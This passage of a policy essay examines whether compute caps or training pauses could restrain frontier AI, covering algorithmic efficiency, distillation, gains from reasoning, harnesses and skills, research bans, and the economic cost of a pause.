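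*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also estimates a factor of about 3 a year. It tracks the falling price of running models on benchmarks and removes the part of the fall due to cheaper hardware. The result seems to support the older figure, but it concerns the cost of using a model, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a capability that some model already has, and it is probably closer to 10 than to 3. At that rate, a cap a hundred times below today's frontier would keep today's best capabilities out of new models for about two years. The catch-up rate is a poor guide to capabilities that no model has yet reached, largely because of distillation.

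### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer gives a strong model, the *teacher*, many questions or tasks and trains another model, the *student*, on the answers. The student can reach a similar level with less training because it learns from clear worked examples, whereas the teacher had to work out the patterns in an enormous amount of raw text.

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, probably explains some of the fast catch-up that Scher measured, though nobody knows how much. If it explains most of the catch-up, efficiency gains weaken caps less than a 60-fold yearly rate suggests. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* made this point about gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that may have been trained this way. If it was, the figure for its training compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger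 model, without which the small one could not have been made.

A cap on the frontier would therefore weaken distillation by preventing anyone from training stronger teachers. Developers could still distill existing models, because the draft treaty lets people keep using them, and some took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. New models under the cap might then approach the best models from before it. To go well beyond them, developers would need another source of improvement. In tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answers, a student can learn from its own successes, but this requires more training, which the cap limits.

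The same argument applies much less to the EU's threshold, because developers who accept the duties can still train stronger models. Each new frontier model can then serve as a teacher for models below the threshold.

### Do small training runs get the same gains?

Using a single value of g means assuming that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the largest gains depended on scale.

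Researchers started with an earlier estimate that training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most saved less than half the compute, and together they increased training efficiency less than tenfold. Because the savings overlapped, combining the improvements saved much less compute than multiplying their separate effects would suggest.

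Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more at large scale, cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains the study could reconstruct.

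For very small runs of about 10^16 FLOP, the study suggests that methods improved only about 20-fold in ten years. At that rate, a g of about 1.35, a hundredfold gap would take about 15 years to close.

This is the best evidence that caps could last longer than the table implies, but it supports a cap of 10^24 FLOP less than it first appears to. The Transformer's full advantage shows up at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study's figure for a large training run in 2023. The proposed cap is nearly 80 times as high, so developers who obeyed it would keep all of that advantage. They would lose future methods that pay off only above 10^24 FLOP, and might never discover them, since such methods can look unpromising in small tests.

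The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer the researchers trained had about 29 million parameters, and they say the results are sensitive to small errors in the trend. They did not test better training data or anything invented after 2023.

Data seem to matter a lot for small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient and the newer recipes 3.7 times. The gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to roughly 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is again well below 3, though it leaves out post-training and anything companies keep secret.

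Patel and Han think that careful selection of data may help small models more than large ones, because a small model has less capacity to waste on poor text. They also think research on the models themselves has mainly let developers use more compute without the training run breaking down. A cap would make that research largely useless, but developers could still improve their data.

### Large models improve too

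Better methods also raise what a developer can achieve with very large amounts of compute. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Where the law allows the frontier to advance, models trained below a threshold may stay behind it even as they improve quickly.

Models from small training runs may not stay far behind those from large ones. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This is a rough measure of the lag between small and large runs, because it compares companies in two countries, and Chinese companies are also training large models.

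A model that trails the frontier is at a commercial disadvantage, but it can still be dangerous. If it can help someone build a biological weapon, it can do so whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. The better model might help others defend themselves, but a regulator who relies on that has to let the frontier advance. Under a worldwide cap, no larger model would be available for defence, but developers of smaller models would also lose a source of new methods and have no larger model whose outputs they could train on.

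### Could researchers go on inventing under a cap?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a sufficiently strict cap might reduce g as well as the size of models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers needed for past innovations. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers described their training in detail. Barnett then used the original research on each innovation to estimate the total operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

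An innovation that takes few operations to test can still need powerful hardware, and vice versa. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, took hardly any operations to test but needed hardware about as fast as 50 of Nvidia's H100s. For a quarter of the innovations, the number of operations was negligible, usually because the new method did the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check it without training a whole model.

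Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under various caps. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so even strict enforcement would leave researchers with enough hardware for many useful experiments.

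The count gives every innovation equal weight. That could matter a lot if the most valuable ones took a lot of compute to develop, but the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the progress they measured, took little. Its inventors used a machine with about 1 per cent of the speed of eight H100s.

The growth in the compute used to develop innovations makes it less certain that invention would continue under a cap. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14. Both grew faster than the price of computing fell. If this continues to 2028, the typical innovation will involve about 10^24 operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But researchers use more compute partly because they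 have it, so the growth doesn't show how much they would need if they had to economise.

Barnett lists several other limitations:

- Published papers leave out failed experiments and early exploration, so the true amount of compute used was higher.
- The totals cover the first paper on each idea. They omit the earlier research it built on and most of the later work that showed whether it held up in larger models.
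- Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret, and those may have taken more compute.
- Post-training innovations are missing.
- Some papers don't report their hardware, and companies may prefer to hide it.
- Developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek invented 5 of the 17 innovations listed for its model.

Including most of the omitted compute would probably show caps slowing progress more than the study found. The main counterargument is that scarcity would lead researchers to run smaller tests, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that need less compute. DeepSeek's engineers adapted in a similar way to their slower chips, as did the electronics companies that had to give up CFC-113. Barnett's conclusion that a cap alone would not dramatically slow progress seems right for the first few years, when researchers would still have plenty of ideas they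 could test with little compute. After that, experiments would need more compute, and the cap could slow progress more.

### A sudden improvement at OpenAI

More recent evidence about the speed of progress comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gives the *pretraining loss* of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before.

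OpenAI measured the loss, or prediction error, of 13 models released since 2022 on the same sample of its own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

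This can't simply be converted into a new value of g. The analysis relates the loss to each model's release date, not its training compute, so better methods, larger training runs or both could have caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum commenter suggests that both did. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its technical problems, applied the accumulated research and then quickly scaled up its runs.

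The measurement is also open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into units partway through the series. But the later fall is large, and the blogger doubts that it is just an artefact.

If gw is right, OpenAI has experienced something a little like a cap on pretraining. Its models' loss hardly improved for two years, which suggests that better methods alone do not achieve much while training runs stay the same size. But research accumulated, and the company could use it as soon as it scaled up again. A temporary cap might similarly end with a sudden improvement when governments lift it.

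OpenAI's models nevertheless became far more capable in those two years. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from *reinforcement learning*, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. A cap that counted only pretraining would leave out reinforcement learning and give developers good reason to do more of it. Counting every stage of training would close that particular gap.

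### Training in many places at once

Large training runs normally take place in one data centre, or in a few linked by very fast connections. *Distributed training* uses methods that need less communication between chips, so chips in separate places can work on the same model. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes one such run that produced a model with 72 billion parameters.

Distributed training doesn't reduce the number of operations that a model needs. A developer who used it to exceed a cap would be breaking the law, so it is an enforcement problem, like the secret production of CFC-11. But a developer who trains a more efficient model can stay within the cap. Distributed training can become a workaround if a rule limits the size of each data centre and not the total training compute.

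Splitting training across many small data centres matters to a cap mainly because inspectors find large data centres much more easily than small ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count this kind of distributed training and more efficient methods among the main difficulties in checking compliance. They conclude that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The two problems make each other worse, since a model that needs less compute also needs fewer sites.

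### Lowering the cap

The obvious response is to lower the cap as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should review the cap regularly and use capability tests to decide how far to lower it. The panel would lower it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than any model before it.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 in about four years to hold capabilities constant. At a factor of 10, it would have to do so in two years. The draft treaty requires no approval for training below 10^22, so any further cuts would ban work that was originally free from oversight.

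A falling cap restricts a growing number of smaller companies, universities and narrow-purpose models that were never its target, unless officials examine and exempt each one. Enforcement also becomes more intrusive, because a dangerous training run would need fewer chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that the whole approach would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

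There is also pressure to raise thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU move its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because frontier developers now use so much compute that the lower figure no longer separates the riskiest models from the rest. A legislature could face calls in the same year to raise its threshold, because ordinary models exceed it, and to lower it, because dangerous models might soon fit under it, and both concerns could be valid.

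Pachocki proposes using pretraining loss as a shared measure for limits. Under the plan, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit would automatically account for better methods, because a more efficient model would reach it with less compute. But loss depends on the test text and how a model divides it up, so companies are hard to compare. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, and according to Lorica, Anthropic has warned that companies would have an incentive to rely on that more heavily. A regulator would probably need to limit both loss and total training compute, for much the same reason that the chip rules needed more than one limit.

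### Restricting the research

Governments could instead try to reduce g. The draft treaty would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, including work on more efficient training and on distributed training. Barnett thinks some restriction of this kind would probably be needed to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Banning research into more efficient training methods would be unusual for a restriction. The CFC treaty depended on companies searching for alternatives. With AI, that search would be part of the danger, because a method that makes a harmless model cheaper to train usually does the same for a harmful one. A ban would also deprive hospitals and small companies of cheaper models that nobody objects to.

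Research is harder to inspect than chips. The draft treaty relies on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers, and Barnett suggests that governments could keep track of the relatively few people able to advance the frontier. But those people could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and states may not let foreign inspectors into secret military programmes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaking sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the risk of extinction far worse. Someone who thinks that risk is remote would see the research ban as a very large sacrifice to make a compute cap last a few years longer.

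Restrictions on researchers also depend on people doing the research. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. The treaty would leave existing models running, so if those models could do useful research on training, inspectors would also have to monitor what the models were working on.

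## How much more capable can AI become while training is frozen?

If governments stopped developers from training new frontier models, people could still get more out of the existing ones. They could allow a model more time on each task, write better software around it, give it better instructions, check its answers and train it a little further. Most of this would be legal under a pause, but it would become a workaround if it produced the abilities the pause was meant to prevent.

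The idea comes largely from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares very different techniques by estimating how much more training compute a model would need to improve as much without them. If a model trained with C operations and then enhanced by a technique performs as well as an ordinary model trained with C′ operations, the technique's *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C. Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain above 5. The table gives one example of each route.

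| Route | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Asking the model to work step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Agent software | Copies of a model share a programming task and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on one benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Better context | Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
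| Checking | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Light further training | Teaching the model to use a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and don't put much confidence in any single one. Developers have also achieved much of the available improvement since 2023. Current models reason at length before they answer, and companies sell them with agent software included. A pause would start from those models, so further gains would depend on how much more the same techniques can add.

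### More time on each task

A model that reasons for longer can break a problem into steps, find mistakes and try another approach. The computing required grows with the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how much a larger token limit helps on cybersecurity tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, it estimated the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate for one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. In a separate study of simulated attacks on computer networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance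 by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

Such attempts can be cheap. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a blog post, quotes AISI's July 2026 estimates of about $85 for a 100-million-token attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither model finished the simulated attack, so the estimates don't cover the cost of a successful one.

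Outside cybersecurity, the gains vary much more from one benchmark to another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared scores under the token limits that testers normally use with scores under much larger ones. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and by about as much on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software problems, nearly doubling an already generous limit added 0.3 points. Scores on a medical benchmark also hardly changed. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can test its own work, for example by running code.

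A pause in training would also limit what a larger token budget can achieve, because it would stop the improvement that comes from newer models. AISI found that older models gained less from extra tokens than newer ones did. In its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, GPT-4o from 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 2026 completed 9.8.

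*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), an analysis written for a MIRI fellowship, estimates how much training can be replaced by running a model for longer. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models trained with 10^25 achieved with 111,300, or about 14 times as many tokens to make up for having a tenth of the training. (The paper gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25, which doesn't quite fit those token counts.) Performance eventually levelled off in every period the analysis covered. Extra run-time compute can therefore probably make up for a tenfold difference in training, but there is little evidence that it can make up for a thousandfold one.

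### Checking the answers

Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem half the time, and that a perfect checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Whenever an answer fails, the model tries again. If the tries are independent, two in a row fail 25 per cent of the time, so the model succeeds 75 per cent of the time. With three tries, it succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time. For a success rate p and k tries, the chance of at least one success is:

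1 − (1 − p)^k

The extra computation is modest, because the model stops as soon as an answer passes the check. If it is allowed three tries, it will make 1.75 on average. Some checkers, such as the programs that verify mathematical proofs, are nearly perfect.

In practice, models tend to repeat their errors. A model with a 50 per cent success rate may solve half of the problems every time and the other half never, in which case more tries don't help. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave a small OpenAI model 64 tries at each of 100 legal problems, and it never solved 47 of them. With even a 5 per cent chance of success on each independent try, it would have solved about 96 per cent of such problems.

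Checkers also make mistakes. Imagine one that accepts every right answer but also accepts 20 per cent of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%

More tries can't get the model past this limit, because it stops at the first answer the checker accepts. On a harder problem that the model gets right one time in ten, the ceiling is 36 per cent. A weak checker therefore helps least on hard problems, where people most need help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier research that found such a ceiling when models checked their code with ordinary software tests. In that research, the best number of tries was often small.

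McFadyen and colleagues measured how much reliable feedback helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 percentage points when the testers told it whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they did not. Even the smaller figure overstates the practical gain, because the testers counted a question as solved if any of the model's answers was correct. On a problem with no known solution, a user would still have to work out which answer to trust.

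### Better agent software

A *harness* is the software that turns a model into an agent. It gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model chooses, and controls how much of the earlier work the model sees at each step.

Some harnesses appear to make a model perform much better. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. On a benchmark of command-line work, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 76.4 per cent of the tasks with the system's harness and 58.0 per cent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. But the system was scored on the same tasks it used in its search, so part of the gain may be specific to them.

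Comparisons of ordinary harnesses find much smaller effects. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three popular harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the tasks, depending on the harness, while the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15. Some models were exceptions, including one that scored 14 points higher in one harness than in another.

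Other studies mostly agree. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3 per cent of the variation in success to the harness, 2.7 per cent to the model and far more to the task. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither product beat METR's default harnesses with the models tested. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness on a fixed model and found no significant improvement, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. The study used only 50 tasks, so it could have missed a modest gain.

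Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. During a pause, a harness that uses fewer tokens would let people get more work from the same chips. A good harness also matters more when a model can see only a little text at once. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), shortening old material and interrupting stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 under a tight limit on text.

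Better software can make a model more reliable without letting it do anything new. In Kim and colleagues' legal test, improving the harness, the software that runs the model, raised the success rate on a single try by 25 percentage points. But with 64 tries per problem, the model solved 56 of the 100 problems with the new harness and 53 with the old one. They also found a case where a new harness did let a model do something new. Asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, a small model never found the relevant passage in 128 tries, because its harness kept searching with the original question. A new harness searched for the name it had just found, and the model answered correctly 122 times.

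We can't tell from the existing evidence how much more AI could improve while training is frozen. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that harnesses had a large effect, but they warn that its size depends on which harness is chosen as the baseline, and that there is too little data over time to measure progress.

### Better instructions

Written instructions have produced larger and more consistent gains than most changes of harness. A *skill* is a folder of files that explains how to do a type of task, sometimes with sample code. An agent reads it when needed, so it adds little overhead beyond the tokens for reading it.

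*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved. The gain was 29 points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering, perhaps because models already know more about programming. When three of the agents wrote their own skills first, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills.

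That weakness may not last. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that refines skills automatically, starting from a generic file. It reached 60.7 per cent on the same benchmark, compared with 56.4 for skills written by people and 45.5 with no skills. If such methods work widely, models could improve their own instructions during a pause without a human expert.

### Further training

A small amount of training can change a model considerably. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could improve a small open-weight model using eight Nvidia A100 chips for up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the model's score on a software benchmark from 32.9 to 53.7 per cent by changing both the training and the harness. Even at full speed for a whole day, the chips would have done only about 2 × 10^20 operations, or 0.2 per cent of the separate 10^23 FLOP limit that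 MIRI's draft treaty sets for post-training.

But the agents started from a model that had only been pretrained. The finished version its developer had already released scored 55.4 per cent, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra achieved. The experiment shows how little it takes to bring out abilities that pretraining has already made possible, which is different from exceeding the best existing models.

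Heavier post-training is probably the most powerful way to make an existing model more capable, and it did so at OpenAI while the company's pretraining stalled. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. For a time, such training offered gains comparable to those from pretraining for a tiny fraction of the cost, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

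The philosopher Toby Ord has described a training loop that developers might use. A model spends a long time on difficult problems, and developers train it on its best answers until it can produce similar ones quickly. Then they give the improved model harder problems and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for such a loop are in place, but public data don't show whether companies are running one.

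Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more run-time compute. If so, a limit on post-training would restrain this route quite well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are limited and that the cost of any given capability falls quickly. But much of that fall comes from new models replacing old ones, so it would slow if nobody could train new models.

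### What a moratorium leaves out

One supporter of moratoriums on new data centres argues that they would freeze only half of what makes AI capable. He or she divides capability into six layers: pretraining, post-training, run-time compute, agent software, context, and the digital surroundings in which agents work, such as databases designed for them. A moratorium restricts the first three and hardly touches the others. A harness, the software that runs an agent, may be a few hundred lines of code, and a skill, a set of instructions added to the agent's context, is a text file. Satellites can't detect either, and testing a new one takes far less compute than training a model. Even a successful moratorium might therefore leave the world with agents more productive than much of the workforce.

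The same source also gives two reasons why the gains could be limited. Gains from software and instructions may level off, perhaps after doubling or tripling a model's effective capability. The harness comparisons give this some support, though the results for skills suggest there are more gains to find. Run-time compute might also become scarce, which would slow any method that relies on many attempts. That is plausible if governments stop data centre construction, but a pause on training alone would free chips for running existing models.

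Teams of agents may also need smarter models before they work well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) treats it as an open question when a team does better than one strong model with tools. If teams do need smarter models, a training pause would hold them back too.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that existing laws, such as the EU's compute threshold and the American chip controls, assume that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capabilities. Under that assumption, regulators could watch a few large companies and roughly predict what they would build. If progress comes from reasoning and other methods, more companies may reach the frontier, and the EU's rules for "models" may fit agents badly. Caputo suggests requiring more transparency and monitoring other inputs, such as data and run-time compute. He expected pretraining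 to stall, which looks less likely since OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026, but a compute threshold can miss capabilities gained by other methods even while pretraining is advancing.

### Which harms need a new model?

Whether these gains defeat a pause depends on its purpose. MIRI mainly fears AI that far surpasses people. Nothing measured so far suggests that better software or longer reasoning could turn today's models into such AI, because the gains tend to level off and the hardest problems often stay unsolved. A pause meant to prevent it could therefore work for some time, provided that the pause also limited post-training and that existing models did not themselves find a new way to make AI more capable.

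A pause in training would do much less about cyber-attacks. Existing models already complete long sequences of an attack, get further with a larger budget, and get quick feedback on whether a step has worked. Anyone can keep an open-weight model and improve the software around it, so a pause that began now might come too late. It might also come too late to prevent job losses, if companies can replace workers by building better agents from the models they already have.

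It is harder to tell how much more AI could help people make biological weapons while training is frozen. Laboratory work gives slow and unreliable feedback, which should make repeated attempts less useful. But the large effect of skills on scientific tasks is a reason for caution, because a model that can't do a dangerous task in a safety test today might be able to do it with instructions that somebody writes next year.

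For this reason, Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Governments planning a pause could similarly test existing models with large token budgets, good harnesses and expert instructions, then stop training early enough to leave room for the improvements that will follow.

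## Would models that already exist make a pause cheap?

During a pause in training, companies could keep selling their existing models, and a lawyer or programmer who used one would notice no difference at first. Refrigerator makers had to redesign their products when they could no longer use CFCs, but AI users would not have to change anything. They would miss only the improvements that the next models would have brought.

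Existing models are therefore the permitted alternative, and b is the benefit people get from them.

### A gap that widens

Let N(t) be the value people would get from AI in year t if training continued, and F(t) the value they would get that year from frozen models. For a pause of T years:

cost = [N(1) − F(1)] + [N(2) − F(2)] + … + [N(T) − F(T)]

F(t) can grow too, because more people start using the models and developers build better software around them. Suppose AI is worth 100 in the year before the pause and its value would grow by 50 per cent a year with new models and 20 per cent without them.

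| Year of the pause | With new models | With frozen models | Gap | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 225 | 144 | 81 | 111 |
| 3 | 338 | 173 | 165 | 276 |

On these numbers, a three-year pause costs about nine times as much as a one-year pause, because the gap is larger each year. But if new models raised the growth rate only from 20 to 25 per cent, a three-year pause would cost about 40 instead of 276. The cost depends mostly on how much of AI's growing value comes from new models rather than from people learning to use the ones they have.

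Nobody seems to have estimated well how much a pause would cost. In a forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asks how much economic growth the world would lose over one year, five years or longer if training stopped at roughly the level of today's best models. People could still improve the software, reorganise their companies and retrain the models a little, perhaps with a hundredth of the original compute each year. Charlie_Guthmann writes that great analysis of the question is hard to find, and mostly uses the post to ask for some.

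The sum also leaves out what happens after the pause. If developers quickly catch up to where they would have been without it, the loss soon ends, but if every later model arrives three years late, people keep losing something each year until progress levels off.

### Many people have barely started

The best reason to expect a pause to cost little is that most people don't yet use what existing models can do. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies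 reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

A business can take years to retrain staff, connect its records to a model and decide which jobs to hand over. If this work is what holds most companies back, a better model next spring would help them little, and F(t) would keep growing for a long time without one.

But use may also be low because some companies tried AI and found that it wasn't good enough for their work. They would gain nothing from a pause in which everyone else learned to use existing models, and might gain a lot from the next model. The surveys only count users, so they can't distinguish companies that are slow to adopt AI from those waiting for a better model.

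A pause would also free up chips for serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of an AI company's computing, in which 64 per cent goes to research that makes models more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers. In its example of a slower pace, the share for that research falls to 19 per cent and the share for customers rises to 51. The company could then do about 2.7 times as much work for customers on the same chips, by serving more customers or letting the models spend longer on each task.

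IFP, an American think tank, similarly proposes that if automated AI research becomes too risky, governments should encourage companies to move computing power and staff into applications, wider use and safety. It expects "huge value" from spreading existing capabilities.

The companies would keep their revenue, at least at first. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion in hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Such a company could support itself with its current models for some time.

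How long frontier companies could rely on sales of their existing models during a pause would depend on who else had to stop. SmarterX, which publishes research on AI in business, reports that its founder expects open-weight models to match today's best within six to twelve months. If a pause did not cover their developers, customers would have a cheaper equivalent and the frontier companies would have to cut their prices. Users would benefit, but the companies would have a growing reason to want the pause lifted.

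### Rules that send chips to customers

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants to slow it, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which lists four tentative options for turning the idea into law.

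| Option | What a company would have to do | A weakness the group names |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary stop | Use all its computing to run models for outside customers | Companies can prepare training data before the rule starts |
| Minimum shares | Use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Training data can come back from customers |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
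| Limit on risk | Keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below a set level, such as 1% a month | Companies will press the assessors for low estimates |

The temporary stop is the simplest option. A company would have to leave idle any computing that customers didn't use, so it could not train anything. The group thinks the government could impose the stop with very little preparation and keep it until one of the other options was ready.

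A pause would still leave some room for progress. Before it took effect, a company could use its models to generate large amounts of training data and store the data for later. During the pause, its engineers could also find ways to run existing models more efficiently, so the same chips could do more work.

The minimum shares would let some training resume. With 70 per cent of computing reserved for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, 5 per cent would remain for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities about as much as spending another 5 per cent of computing on them directly.

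The proposal requires publication because a regulator could rarely tell safety research from capabilities research. Most projects involve both, and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. But if the company has to publish the results, it pays for all the computing while its competitors share any benefit, so it has little reason to pass off capabilities work as safety work. An auditor would then only need to check that the work had been published.

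Researchers who must publish their code may avoid testing the company's best methods, because the code would reveal them, and their findings may then not apply to the models that matter. The group would therefore allow exceptions for things like code that reveals a model's design. It would start the minimum at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it to 25 per cent once the arrangement worked.

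The 70 per cent reserved for customers has a different loophole. An AI company could sell computing time to an outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. Officially, the company would be serving a customer. The company could also train on records of its ordinary customers' work. The group suggests that companies promise to do neither, and that the promise be enforced through auditors with the same access as employees, protection for whistleblowers and heavy penalties.

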